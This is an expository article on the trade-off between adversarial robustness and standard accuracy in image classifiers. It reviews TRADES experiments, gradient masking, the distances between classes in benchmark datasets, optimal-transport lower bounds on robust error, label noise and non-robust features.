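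Zhang and colleagues also objected that plain adversarial training lacked theoretical guarantees. Later work has partly filled that gap. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) reports that, for two classes whose inputs have a probability density, minimising the worst-case surrogate loss also minimises robust error, as long as the best robust classifier is essentially unique.

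### What happens as 1/λ rises

Zhang and colleagues trained networks at ten values of 1/λ between 0.1 and 5. For CIFAR-10 they used ResNet-18, a residual network with 18 layers, and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031. For MNIST they used a small convolutional network and a budget of 0.1, a third of the usual one. They measured robust accuracy with PGD, using 20 steps on CIFAR-10 and 40 on MNIST. Six of the ten settings gave these results:

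| 1/λ | CIFAR-10 standard | CIFAR-10 robust | MNIST standard | MNIST robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% | 99.41% | 91.1% |
| 0.4 | 87.9% | 41.5% | 99.35% | 93.2% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% | 99.28% | 94.8% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% | 99.29% | 95.5% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% | 99.24% | 95.6% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% | 99.16% | 95.7% |

On CIFAR-10, the standard error roughly doubled over the sweep, from 8.7% to 18.3%, while the boundary error halved, from 64.8% to 31.1%. Each point of standard accuracy lost brought a steadily smaller gain in robust accuracy, from more than 6 points between parameter values of 0.1 and 0.2 to a third of a point between 4 and 5.

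On MNIST, standard accuracy fell by only a quarter of a percentage point, probably because the task is easier, as Zhang and colleagues suggest. The small perturbation budget does not seem to be the whole reason, because in a separate test at the usual budget of 0.3, a larger network had 99.48% standard accuracy after TRADES training and 99.50% after ordinary training.

They also trained the larger CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues had used, and compared the methods under 20-step PGD:

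| Method | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 87.30% | 47.04% |
| TRADES, 1/λ = 1 | 88.64% | 49.14% |
| TRADES, 1/λ = 6 | 84.92% | 56.61% |

At 1/λ = 1, TRADES beat plain adversarial training on both accuracy and robustness, so plain adversarial training had lost more accuracy than its robustness required. These 2019 results used weaker attacks than researchers use now. The stronger AutoAttack lowers the last network's robust accuracy to 53.08%.

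### When TRADES looks more robust than it is

Some networks trained with TRADES lose far more than 3 points under a stronger test. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained networks on CIFAR-100 with 1/λ = 3 and identical settings apart from the random seed. Two of the runs came out like this:

| Run | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, 10-step PGD | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack |
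|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.6% | 24.4% | 20.3% |
| Unstable | 55.9% | 28.7% | 10.4% |

The unstable run is only about half as robust as the regular one, although it seems to improve on both measures when judged by PGD alone.

The cause is gradient masking. The loss around each picture becomes so jagged that gradient-based attacks miss damaging perturbations. Square Attack, the random search in AutoAttack, uses no gradients and finds many of them. Li and colleagues trace the problem to the TRADES penalty. Because it compares one output with another, not with a label, a network can reduce it by making the attack fail instead of by becoming robust. At the start of one unstable episode, the gradient of the penalty spiked repeatedly while the gradient of the ordinary loss stayed fairly steady.

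Li and colleagues trained ten networks at each of several settings and counted a run as unstable if its accuracy was at least 8 points higher under PGD than under Square Attack. At every batch size, all ten runs were unstable when 1/λ was 1, but at most one in ten was when 1/λ was 6. Larger batches and lower learning rates also reduced instability in some settings. Some runs recovered on their own. Li and colleagues propose adding random noise to the inputs whenever a measure of gradient masking passes a threshold.

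This casts some doubt on the 2019 sweep's results for small 1/λ. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues used a batch size of 128 and a learning rate of 0.1, the same values at which every CIFAR-100 run with 1/λ = 1 or 3 was unstable. Instability is less likely with ten classes than with a hundred, so the sweep may be unaffected. If it was affected, the robust accuracies at low 1/λ are too high, and raising 1/λ increased robustness by more than the table shows.

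### Is the curve a law?

The objective largely determines the direction of the curve, so the sweep supports the theory less strongly than Zhang and colleagues claimed when they wrote that it "verifies our theory on the trade-off between robustness and accuracy".

Call the ordinary loss A, the penalty P and the weight w. Suppose that f₁ minimises A + w₁P, that f₂ minimises A + w₂P, and that w₂ is larger than w₁. Each is the best for its own weight, so

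A(f₁) + w₁P(f₁) ≤ A(f₂) + w₁P(f₂)

A(f₂) + w₂P(f₂) ≤ A(f₁) + w₂P(f₁)

Adding the two lines and simplifying gives P(f₂) ≤ P(f₁), and the first line then gives A(f₂) ≥ A(f₁). Raising the weight therefore never increases the penalty or reduces the ordinary loss. This holds for any penalty, even one unrelated to robustness.

The argument applies to exact minimisers and training losses, so it does not strictly guarantee how accuracy on test images will change. But it does give reason to expect a smooth decline, whether or not the data contain a conflict. The size of the decline is more informative. If training had found a single network that minimised both terms, the curve would have been flat, as it nearly is on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, training found no such network with ResNet-18, 50,000 labelled images and this method. Any limit that could explain an accuracy loss, from the data distribution to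 the training algorithm, would produce the same slope.

A fundamental tradeoff would also have to hold across methods. If another method reaches higher standard accuracy at the same robust accuracy, with the same network and data, the original curve was not the limit.

### Accuracy lost without any gain in robustness

Several groups have found that adversarial training reduces accuracy more than it needs to. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022), in *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-Off*, found that in certain directions it increases the margin (the distance from training images to the decision boundary) more than is warranted, which hurts accuracy. Their method, helper-based adversarial training (HAT), limits this increase by adding examples with deliberately wrong labels. They report a notable gain in standard accuracy without a loss of robustness.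 *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (2022) also finds excessive margins and calls them a partial cause of the trade-off.

*Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) suggests that it is also wasteful to fully perturb the training pictures very close to the boundary, because this lowers standard accuracy and adds almost no robustness. Its experiment used plain adversarial training and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and counted a picture as very close if an attack with a tenth of the usual budget already fooled the network. Reducing the perturbations for these pictures to that tenth, or to nothing, barely changed robustness, and a suitable reduction improved standard accuracy. Robustness fell sharply when the perturbations were weakened for all the other pictures instead.

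Xue, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training*, argue that training on a fixed weighted sum of standard and adversarial loss misses the best attainable trade-offs, because the gradients of the two losses often point in different directions and training gets stuck. Their method adjusts the combined gradient according to the angle between the two losses' gradients, and they report better standard accuracy and robustness across several networks and datasets.

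The clearest test on TRADES itself comes from Waseda, Chang and Echizen (2024), in *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off*. The penalty is meant to move the prediction for the perturbed picture towards the prediction for the original, but they noticed that it also moves the prediction for the original towards the one for the perturbed picture. They blocked this second effect. They also used separate batch normalisation layers, which rescale a network's internal values using averages over the current batch, for the original and perturbed pictures, and added a loss that fits the prediction for the perturbed picture to its label.

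With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the results under AutoAttack were:

| Method | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 81.25% | 48.54% |
| Modified TRADES | 85.62% | 48.58% |
| Modified, without blocking the second pull | 82.13% | 48.97% |
| Modified, without separate normalisation | 80.90% | 49.93% |

The full modification raised standard accuracy by more than 4 points without reducing robustness, using the same kind of network and the same data. In the 2019 sweep, a smaller gain, from 81.7% to 85.2%, came with a 2.4-point drop in robust accuracy. So the TRADES curve is not a limit set by the data or even the network.

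The repaired methods still trade standard accuracy for robustness. Waseda and colleagues also developed a version that compares the network's internal representations instead of its final predictions. With a wide residual network on CIFAR-10, it reached 90.81% standard and 51.19% robust accuracy. When they raised the training budget from 8/255 to 9/255, robust accuracy rose to 52.60% and standard accuracy fell to 89.83%.

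## Are real image classes far enough apart for robustness to cost nothing?

Image classes in the usual benchmark datasets appear to be far enough apart for a classifier to be robust without losing accuracy. Robustness and accuracy can conflict only if some pictures from different classes are within 2ε of each other. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, by Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues, looked for such pairs in four datasets and found none apart from a few bad examples. The paper concludes that the trade-off is not intrinsic. Whether that holds for photographs in general depends on how much we can infer from a finite set of pictures about the pictures outside it.

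### The distance between classes

For every training image, Yang and colleagues found the closest training image with a different label, measured in ℓ∞ distance. They then did the same for every test image, again searching the training set. The smallest distances, with pixel values between 0 and 1, were as follows:

| Dataset | Budget ε | 2ε | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training |
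|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet (nine classes drawn from ImageNet) | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

Every distance exceeds 2ε. The budgets for MNIST and Restricted ImageNet are smaller than usual, but the result also holds at the usual budgets of 0.3 on MNIST and 4/255 on ImageNet, which require distances of 0.6 and about 0.031.

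The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet exclude a few images. One SVHN picture appears twice, once labeled 1 and once labeled 5, so the true minimum distance between classes is zero. Yang and colleagues removed both copies and one very noisy image, out of 73,257. From Restricted ImageNet they removed three pictures that appear as both a cat and a dog, and two noisy ones. These exceptions hardly matter for accuracy, since each contradictory pair forces only one error.

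### A perfect classifier for separated classes

A data distribution is r-separated if the supports of any two classes are at least 2r apart. A class's support is roughly every input of that class that the distribution can produce. Yang and colleagues proved that an r-separated distribution always has a classifier with 100% robust accuracy at a budget of r. The classifier chooses the class whose support is nearest to the input.

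To see why this works, let x be an input of class y, and let the adversary move it to x′, at most r away. Since x belongs to class y, the distance from x′ to class y is at most r. For any input z of another class, the triangle inequality gives

dist(x′, z) ≥ dist(x, z) − dist(x, x′) ≥ 2r − r = r.

No other class is closer to x′ than class y, so the label is right. (A tie can occur only if both distances are exactly r, and any smaller budget rules it out.) Standard accuracy is never lower than robust accuracy, so it is also 100%.

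If the supports of the CIFAR-10 classes were as far apart as their training images, r would be 0.106, or about 27/255, which is more than three times the usual attack budget of 0.031. An image attacked within that budget would be at most 0.031 from its own class and at least 0.181 from every other.

The classifier's scores also change gradually. Each class's score is its distance from the input divided by r, and the classifier picks the class with the lowest score. Moving the input by a distance d changes its distance from each class by at most d, so each score changes by at most d/r. A function whose rate of change is bounded in this way near a point is called locally Lipschitz there. At an unmodified input, the correct class scores 0 and the others score at least 2. An adversary who can move the input by at most r can raise the correct class's score by at most 1 and lower the others by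 at most 1, which is not enough to reverse their order.

Yang and colleagues used this theorem to respond to Tsipras and colleagues, whose construction has overlapping classes and whose proof requires a perturbation budget of at least twice the weak features' mean. They argue that the construction does not describe real images, because images from different classes are separated by several times the usual budget.

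### Matching images to find the lowest possible error

Other researchers have calculated the lowest robust error that any classifier could have on a given set of images. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, did this for two classes by pairing images, one from each class, that the adversary can make identical. Under attack, any classifier must misclassify at least one image in each pair.

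Suppose that pictures are points on a line, with cats at 1, 2 and 9 and dogs at 3, 6 and 12. A cat and a dog conflict if they are at most 2ε apart:

| Budget ε | Conflicts (cat–dog) | Most pairs with no image in common | Lowest robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1–3, 2–3 | 1 | 1/6 |
| 1.5 | 1–3, 2–3, 9–6, 9–12 | 2 | 2/6 |
| 2 | 1–3, 2–3, 2–6, 9–6, 9–12 | 3 | 3/6 |

With a budget of 1, both conflicts involve the dog at 3. A classifier can misclassify that dog and label the other five animals correctly, so counting every conflict would overstate the error. To find the minimum number of errors, take the largest set of conflicting pairs that share no image and count its pairs. Any classifier must make at least one error per pair, and a classical theorem about matchings guarantees that some classifier makes exactly that many.

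The general version uses optimal transport, which finds the way to move one distribution onto another with the lowest average penalty. Here, the penalty for moving a point of one class onto a point of the other is 0 if they are at most 2ε apart and 1 otherwise. If C is the lowest average penalty and the classes are equally common, the lowest robust error is (1 − C)/2. In the example with ε = 1.5, one cat in three cannot be paired with a point of the other class within 2ε, so C = 1/3 and the lowest error is 1/3.

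Bhagoji and colleagues applied the method to 2,000 training images from each of two classes. Under ℓ∞ attacks, the bound for cats and horses in CIFAR-10 stayed at zero up to a budget of about 0.2. For 3s and 7s in MNIST, it stayed at zero until almost 0.5, the budget at which an adversary can turn every image grey. Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, found that the bound for cats and dogs in CIFAR-10 was still zero at 40/255 (about 0.157). On the full CIFAR-10 training set, the bound must rise above zero at a budget of 0.106, half the smallest distance that Yang and colleagues measured. All these budgets are far above 8/255.

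With more than two classes, knowing which pairs of pictures an adversary can make identical is not enough to determine the lowest possible error. For example, an adversary might be able to make any two of three equally likely pictures identical, where each picture comes from a different class. If it can also make all three identical, a classifier can be right on only one, for an error of 2/3. If it can merge only two at a time, a classifier that chooses at random between the two possible labels is right half the time, for an error of 1/2. In *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification*, Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023) turned this reasoning into a linear program for any number of classes.

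In practice, the larger groups hardly affect the bound. Dai and colleagues found about 3 million conflicting triples and 10 million groups of four on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 budget of 3, six times the usual one, but including them did not change the bound. García Trillos, Jacobs and colleagues (2024), in *An Optimal Transport Approach for Computing Adversarial Training Lower Bounds*, likewise report that they could drop the higher-order interactions between classes without harm. The ℓ2 distances between classes are also large. The average distance from a CIFAR-10 image to the nearest image of another class is between 8.2 and 10.9, depending on the class.

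At ordinary budgets, a bound of zero means exactly that no two images of different classes are within 2ε of each other. Yang and colleagues checked this directly, so the bounds don't independently confirm separation. They are more useful for judging trained networks. Dai and colleagues trained a wide residual network with TRADES on 3,000 CIFAR-10 pictures of planes, birds and ships. At an ℓ2 budget where the lowest possible error was near zero, the network's robust error on its own training images was still about 60%, little better than guessing among three classes. Larger networks helped only at the smallest budget tested. So at large budgets, training fails to fit even images that a robust classifier could fit.

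### What a finite sample leaves open

The theorem concerns the supports of the classes, which nobody knows for photographs. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements therefore do not imply perfect accuracy and robustness on the full distribution. They argue that images close to another class must at least be rare, since none appeared in the test sets.

The smallest distance can only shrink as a dataset grows, because every new image may fall closer to another class than any before it. The lower bounds rise for the same reason. Dai and colleagues calculated the lowest possible robust error for the MNIST digits 1, 4 and 7, using first a part and then all of the training set:

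| ℓ2 budget | 1,000 images per class | Full training set (about 6,000 per class) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2% | 0.45% |
| 2.5 | 1.9% | 2.6% |
| 3 | 8.8% | 11.0% |
| 3.5 | 22.8% | 25.9% |

The increases are modest, but they come from only a sixfold increase in data. Pydi and Jog also warn that the bound for the true distributions may not be zero at large budgets. To approximate the images missing from the dataset, they surrounded each known image with Gaussian noise. For two CIFAR-10 classes at an ℓ2 budget of 3, this raised the bound from 0 to 25%. However, the noise had a standard deviation of half the mean distance between images of the two classes, enough to make the classes overlap even without an adversary. The result therefore shows that the bound is sensitive to assumptions about unseen images, but it is weak evidence about real photographs.

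A more serious problem is that samples in many dimensions can look well separated even when the distributions overlap. The construction of Tsipras and colleagues would pass the test, even though every classifier for its distribution provably faces the trade-off. In the example with 10,000 weak features and a budget of 0.06, two inputs of opposite classes differ in each weak feature by noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4. The ℓ∞ distance between them is the largest of these 10,000 differences. In a sample of 50,000 inputs, even the closest pair from different classes would almost certainly be more than 4 apart, over thirty times the required 0.12.

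Yang and colleagues ran a control that points the same way. They gave the images random labels and measured the distances again. In CIFAR-10 the smallest distance between differently labelled training images fell from 0.212 to 0.125, and the smallest distance from a test image to a differently labelled training image fell from 0.220 to 0.098. Both are still above 0.062. By the same argument, some classifier reproduces all these random labels with perfect robustness. But no method can predict random labels for new pictures more than a tenth of the time. (The control did matter for SVHN, where the smallest distance between training images fell to 0.012, and for Restricted ImageNet, where it fell to zero because of duplicates.)

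The measurements show only that the test images of these benchmarks do not conflict with one another or with the training images, so a classifier could in principle reach 100% robust accuracy on them. Yang and colleagues confirmed this by training networks on the test images and reaching at least 99.9% standard and robust accuracy on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10. Standard network designs can therefore represent a function that is accurate and robust on those images, but this is not evidence that a network could learn such a function without training on them.

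### Why the nearest-class rule cannot be used

If each support is replaced with the training images of that class, the theorem's rule becomes nearest-neighbour classification and the proof no longer holds. The proof relies on x being at distance zero from its own class. A new image is in the support of its class but not in the training set, so the closest training image may belong to another class.

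A photograph's nearest neighbour in pixel distance often belongs to another class, so nearest-neighbour rules on raw pixels classify photographs poorly. A control with random labels suggests that pixel distance in CIFAR-10 carries very little information about what a picture shows. When the labels are random, nine out of ten images have a different label from any given one, so the nearest differently labelled image is usually just the nearest image. The average distance to it was 0.476, almost the same as the 0.479 measured with the real labels. Pixel distance carries more information in MNIST, where the average was 0.902 with random labels and 0.990 with real ones.

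A learner has to find the class regions by some other means, and there can be a trade-off in how fast it learns. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) studies how fast a classifier's errors can approach their lowest possible values as the number of training examples grows. For the family of distributions it considers, there is a range of perturbation budgets at which no classifier achieves both the best guaranteed rate for standard error and the best guaranteed rate for robust error. This limit on learning can apply even if a good classifier exists.

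### Smoothness, generalization and dropout

Yang and colleagues considered two reasons why trained networks fall short of the classifier in their theorem. The networks might not be smooth enough around the data, or they might fail to generalize. To estimate smoothness, they used a PGD-like method to search around each test image for the largest ratio of output change to perturbation size. They then averaged these ratios over the test images, so a lower number means a smoother function.

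The experiments used wide residual networks trained on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 0.031 and attacked with ten steps of PGD. One of the training methods, gradient regularization, penalizes large gradients of the loss with respect to the pixels.

| Training | Standard accuracy, training images | Standard accuracy, test images | Robust accuracy, training images | Robust accuracy, test images | Lipschitz estimate |
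|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100.0% | 93.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 426 |
| Gradient regularization | 94.9% | 80.7% | 25.3% | 21.3% | 29 |
| Adversarial training | 99.8% | 83.5% | 93.5% | 43.5% | 26 |
| TRADES, 1/λ = 1 | 99.8% | 85.0% | 88.3% | 43.7% | 28 |
| TRADES, 1/λ = 6 | 98.9% | 84.5% | 91.2% | 48.6% | 13 |

The robust networks are far smoother than the ordinary one, as expected from the theorem. But smoothness alone is not enough for robustness, since gradient regularization gave nearly the same estimated smoothness as adversarial training and only half the robust accuracy.

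An adversarially trained network correctly classifies 99.8% of the CIFAR-10 training images without an attack and 93.5% under attack, so at this budget accuracy and robustness barely conflict on the training set. On test images, the same network loses 16 points of standard accuracy and 50 points of robust accuracy. An ordinarily trained network loses only 6 points of standard accuracy. The robust network is therefore less accurate than the ordinary one mainly on new images.

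Yang and colleagues then added dropout, which randomly switches off some of a network's units during training to discourage it from memorizing examples:

| Dataset and method | Dropout | Standard accuracy, test images | Robust accuracy, training images | Robust accuracy, test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, TRADES with 1/λ = 3 | no | 91.9% | 87.7% | 54.4% |
| SVHN, TRADES with 1/λ = 3 | yes | 94.0% | 70.3% | 62.4% |
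| CIFAR-10, TRADES with 1/λ = 3 | no | 85.6% | 94.3% | 46.6% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES with 1/λ = 3 | yes | 86.4% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | no | 83.5% | 93.5% | 43.5% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | yes | 85.2% | 87.1% | 43.1% |

Adding dropout to TRADES improved both standard and adversarial test accuracy, which is further evidence that the earlier losses were partly avoidable. But the effect on CIFAR-10 was small, and ordinary training with dropout still reached 93.9% standard accuracy, over 7 points more than TRADES.

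On SVHN, dropout reduced the robust generalization gap from 33 points to 8, but two-thirds of that reduction came from worse performance on the training images. The resulting network generalizes fairly well but still fails under attack on more than a third of the test images, so closing the generalization gap is not enough to reach the perfect classifier. Each figure comes from a single training run, so differences of a point or less mean little.

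### Wrong labels and rare pictures

Even if the classes are far apart, a few wrong labels in the training set can make a network vulnerable. Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, accept the separation that Yang and colleagues measured and look for the cause of vulnerability in training. Large networks usually fit every training label, including the wrong ones, which often lowers standard accuracy only a little but can lower robustness much more.

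Suppose inputs fall into 100 equally common clusters, each containing a single class and small enough for the adversary to move any point in it onto any other. Suppose also that 1% of the training labels are wrong. By the theorem of Sanyal and colleagues, about 76,000 training examples are enough to give a 95% probability that every cluster contains a mislabelled one. If every cluster does, a classifier that fits all the training labels is wrong at those points, and the adversary can move any input onto one of them. Robust accuracy is then zero, however far apart the clusters are. Standard accuracy can still be almost perfect, because the classifier need only be wrong at isolated points.

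*The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) also finds that fitting noise can make a model extremely vulnerable even when the true function is robust.

Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, removed the strong assumption about clusters. They proved that for any distribution on a bounded region, a classifier that fits all the labels in a large enough training set with random label errors is vulnerable on at least a quarter of inputs. The training set may have to be enormous, roughly 10^784 examples by their estimate for MNIST at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2, although experiments show the harm with only 50,000.

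They also showed that a much smaller number would not be enough for all distributions and classifiers, so the damage in practice must depend on which functions networks tend to learn. In their experiments, human labellers' mistakes did less harm than random errors at the same rate, so label noise is probably only a partial explanation for real datasets.

A network can lose standard accuracy by not fitting wrong labels. When Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of MNIST, an ordinary network fitted every label. An adversarially trained network misclassified 997 training images, 994 of which had been randomly labelled, but it still fitted most of the roughly 9,000 random labels.

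On the original datasets, robust networks also failed to fit some correctly labelled but unusual pictures, such as a rare kind of cat. When the training set contains only one or two such pictures, a training method cannot easily distinguish them from labelling mistakes. An ordinary network memorizes them and then labels similar test pictures correctly. Sanyal and colleagues found pairs of nearly identical training and test images that the ordinary network got right and the robust one got wrong. Robust CIFAR-10 networks trained with an ℓ2 budget of 0.25 were less accurate on unmodified pictures than ordinary networks, by 2.8 percentage points on the training set and 2.5 on the test set, which fits this account.

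It cannot explain the larger loss of accuracy that Yang and colleagues measured under ℓ∞ attacks. Their adversarially trained network fitted 99.8% of the unmodified training images, including rare ones, but its standard test accuracy was still 10 points lower than the ordinary network's.

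## Do real images contain predictive patterns that a robust model must give up?

Real images contain patterns that help predict the label but can be reversed by an adversary with a tiny perturbation. It is less clear how much accuracy a classifier must lose by ignoring these patterns, because others in the same images may carry the same information. Some of a network's vulnerability also comes from errors in what it learned, and these errors have no predictive value.

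### Useful features that an adversary can reverse

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function f that turns a picture into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. With labels −1 and +1, two averages describe it:

usefulness: E[ y · f(x) ]

robust usefulness: E[ min over x′ within ε of x of y · f(x′) ]

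A feature is useful if the first average is clearly positive. A useful feature is robust if the second average is also positive, and non-robust if the second is negative, which means that under attack the feature points to the wrong class on average. In the constructed distribution of Tsipras and colleagues, with 10,000 weak features and a budget of 0.06, the attack lowers the strong feature's score only from 0.90 to 0.84, but it moves the average of the weak features from 0.95 to −0.95.

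Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, looked for such features in CIFAR-10 images. He tested the principal directions of the data, which are the weighted sums of pixels that vary most from image to image. No single direction was both useful and non-robust, but adding up many non-robust, nearly useless directions produced a useful non-robust feature, as in the constructed distribution.

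Goh also found a flaw in the definition. Combining a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one gives a feature that counts as useful and non-robust, even though the fragile part predicts nothing. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, calls the definition vacuous. He points out that for every robust feature, there is a non-robust one that has the same value on every picture the distribution can produce and differs only on other inputs. The case for non-robust features therefore depends on which features networks actually learn.

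### Images rebuilt from a robust network

Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the non-robust features from the CIFAR-10 training set. They began with a residual network of 50 layers, adversarially trained with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, and treated the values in its last internal layer as the features it uses. For each training picture, they took these steps:

1. Choose another training picture at random as a starting point.
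2. Adjust its pixels over 1,000 steps of gradient descent until the robust network's internal values are close to those for the original picture.
3. Give the result the original picture's label.

The starting picture has nothing to do with the label, so patterns that the robust network ignores should carry no information about the label in the new set. As a control, Ilyas and colleagues built a second set in the same way from an ordinary network. They then trained new networks on both sets by ordinary training and tested them on the original test pictures:

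| Training | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original pictures | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original pictures | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, rebuilt from the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, rebuilt from the ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training on the images rebuilt from the robust network produced a moderately robust network, and PGD attacks of up to 2,500 steps hardly changed the result. Whether ordinary training produces a fragile classifier therefore depends partly on the training images.

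Most of the drop from 95.25% to 85.40% probably comes from rebuilding the pictures rather than from the missing features. Rebuilding them from the ordinary network also lowered accuracy by almost 8 points, even though that network could use fragile features.

### Images that look mislabelled

The more surprising experiment tests whether fragile patterns are enough to learn from. Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each training picture until an ordinary network assigned it to a chosen target class, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for the larger pictures of Restricted ImageNet. They then relabelled the picture as that class. To a person, the result is a set of normal pictures with wrong labels. They trained a new network on this set and tested it on unmodified pictures with their true labels:

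| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Fixed target class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

In the version with fixed targets, every CIFAR-10 picture takes the label of the next class in the list, so all the dogs are labeled "frog". The visible patterns are therefore misleading, and a network that relied on them would call a test dog a frog. The trained network gave 43.7% of test pictures their true label, compared with the 10% expected from guessing, and gave only 16.2% the label of the next class.

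When Ilyas and colleagues made the perturbations with a robust network instead, the result reversed. The new network labelled 5.8% of test pictures correctly and gave 65.5% the next class's label. These perturbations evidently contained little that a new network could use.

The version with random targets is weaker evidence. A perturbation towards "frog" can leave a faint trace of frogs' robust patterns, and with random labels no opposing signal outweighs it. In *Robust Feature Leakage* (2019), Goh trained a linear classifier on this set using only ten provably robust features, and it reached 23.5% accuracy on the real test set. When trained on the set with fixed targets, the classifier reached 6.81%, which is below chance, so he found no such leak there. The fixed-target experiment also rules out the mixed features that Goh had constructed, because a perturbation would reverse only their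 useless part.

Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, repeated the test on five sets of small medical images, with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. Networks trained on the relabelled images had a balanced accuracy (the average over the classes) of 59.24% on tissue slides (guessing gives 11%) and 81.62% on chest X-rays for pneumonia (guessing gives 50%). Robust patterns may account for some of this accuracy, because the study used random targets.

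### What giving up a pattern costs

A robust classifier cannot rely on a pattern that the adversary can reverse. Whether it loses accuracy depends on how much the fragile patterns add to the robust ones. Suppose that robust patterns identify 90 pictures out of 100 and fragile patterns identify 44. If all 44 are among the 90, ignoring the fragile patterns doesn't reduce accuracy. If 5 of the 44 are among the other 10, ignoring them can reduce accuracy by up to 5 percentage points. The experiments with mislabelled pictures estimate roughly how many pictures the fragile patterns identify, but not how many of those the robust patterns miss.

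Mouton and colleagues compared ordinary networks with networks trained by TRADES. Robust training lowered balanced accuracy by 2 to 12 points, including from 88.55% to 76.08% on the tissue slides and from 82.90% to 72.60% on retinal scans. They attribute the drop to the loss of fragile features. That is plausible, but robust training also changes how well a network learns everything else, so the drop does not show how much the fragile features alone contributed.

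The order reversed on pictures altered by blur, noise, compression and similar damage. The robust networks scored 45.78% on the tissue slides and 60.90% on the retinal scans, while the ordinary ones scored 24.89% and 27.72%. So any advantage the ordinary networks had gained from fragile patterns was limited to pictures much like their training images.

All this can be true even when the classes are well separated. For example, suppose an input has two coordinates, y and 0.01y, where y is the label (1 or -1), and the adversary has an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1. The classes are 2 apart, and a classifier that outputs the sign of the first coordinate is perfectly accurate and robust. The second coordinate predicts the label equally well, but the adversary can reverse its sign. A network that gives it a large weight is therefore fragile, even though a perfect classifier exists. Ilyas and colleagues give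 a similar two-dimensional example, in which ordinary training learns a fragile boundary and adversarial training finds a perfect one.

If real classes are separated by more than twice the perturbation budget, some robust function predicts the label at least as well as the fragile patterns do. Giving up those patterns then lowers accuracy only when training fails to find an equally good robust function. On this view, fragile patterns matter because they are easier to learn from the available images, and the conflict between robustness and accuracy arises during learning. Ilyas and colleagues expect robust training to need more examples because it discards part of the information in each one.

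### Perturbations that are only errors of the model

Nakkiran showed that a network also has adversarial examples that contain nothing useful. His attack pushes a picture towards the target class for one network while keeping ten other networks, trained separately on the same task, confident in the true class. This is meant to remove any pattern that the networks have in common. He then repeated the mislabelled-picture experiment with fixed targets. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the results were:

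| Attack | Fools the attacked network | Fools a newly trained network | Accuracy after training on the perturbed pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% |
| Nakkiran's attack | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% |

The new attack fools the network it targets almost as often as PGD does, but it barely works on other networks, and other networks trained on its images learn nothing about the true classes.

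He also built a dataset in which the only real pattern is robust. Each picture is all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. Pixel values are near −1 or +1, so a linear rule can tell black from white under any ℓ∞ perturbation up to 0.9. A residual network was robust after one pass through the data. Once it had been trained to fit 99.9% of the 10,000 labels, including the wrong ones, a perturbation of 0.01 changed its answer on almost every test picture. Removing this kind of fragility need not reduce accuracy on correctly labelled pictures.

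In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accept that such errors exist and say they never meant to deny it. They claim that correcting the errors will not remove the vulnerability, because useful fragile features will remain. They also think Nakkiran's table supports their view, since the perturbations that fail to fool other networks are also the ones from which networks learn nothing. Both sides can be right, but neither has measured what share of a typical network's vulnerability comes from each source, and how much accuracy a robust model must give up depends on that share.

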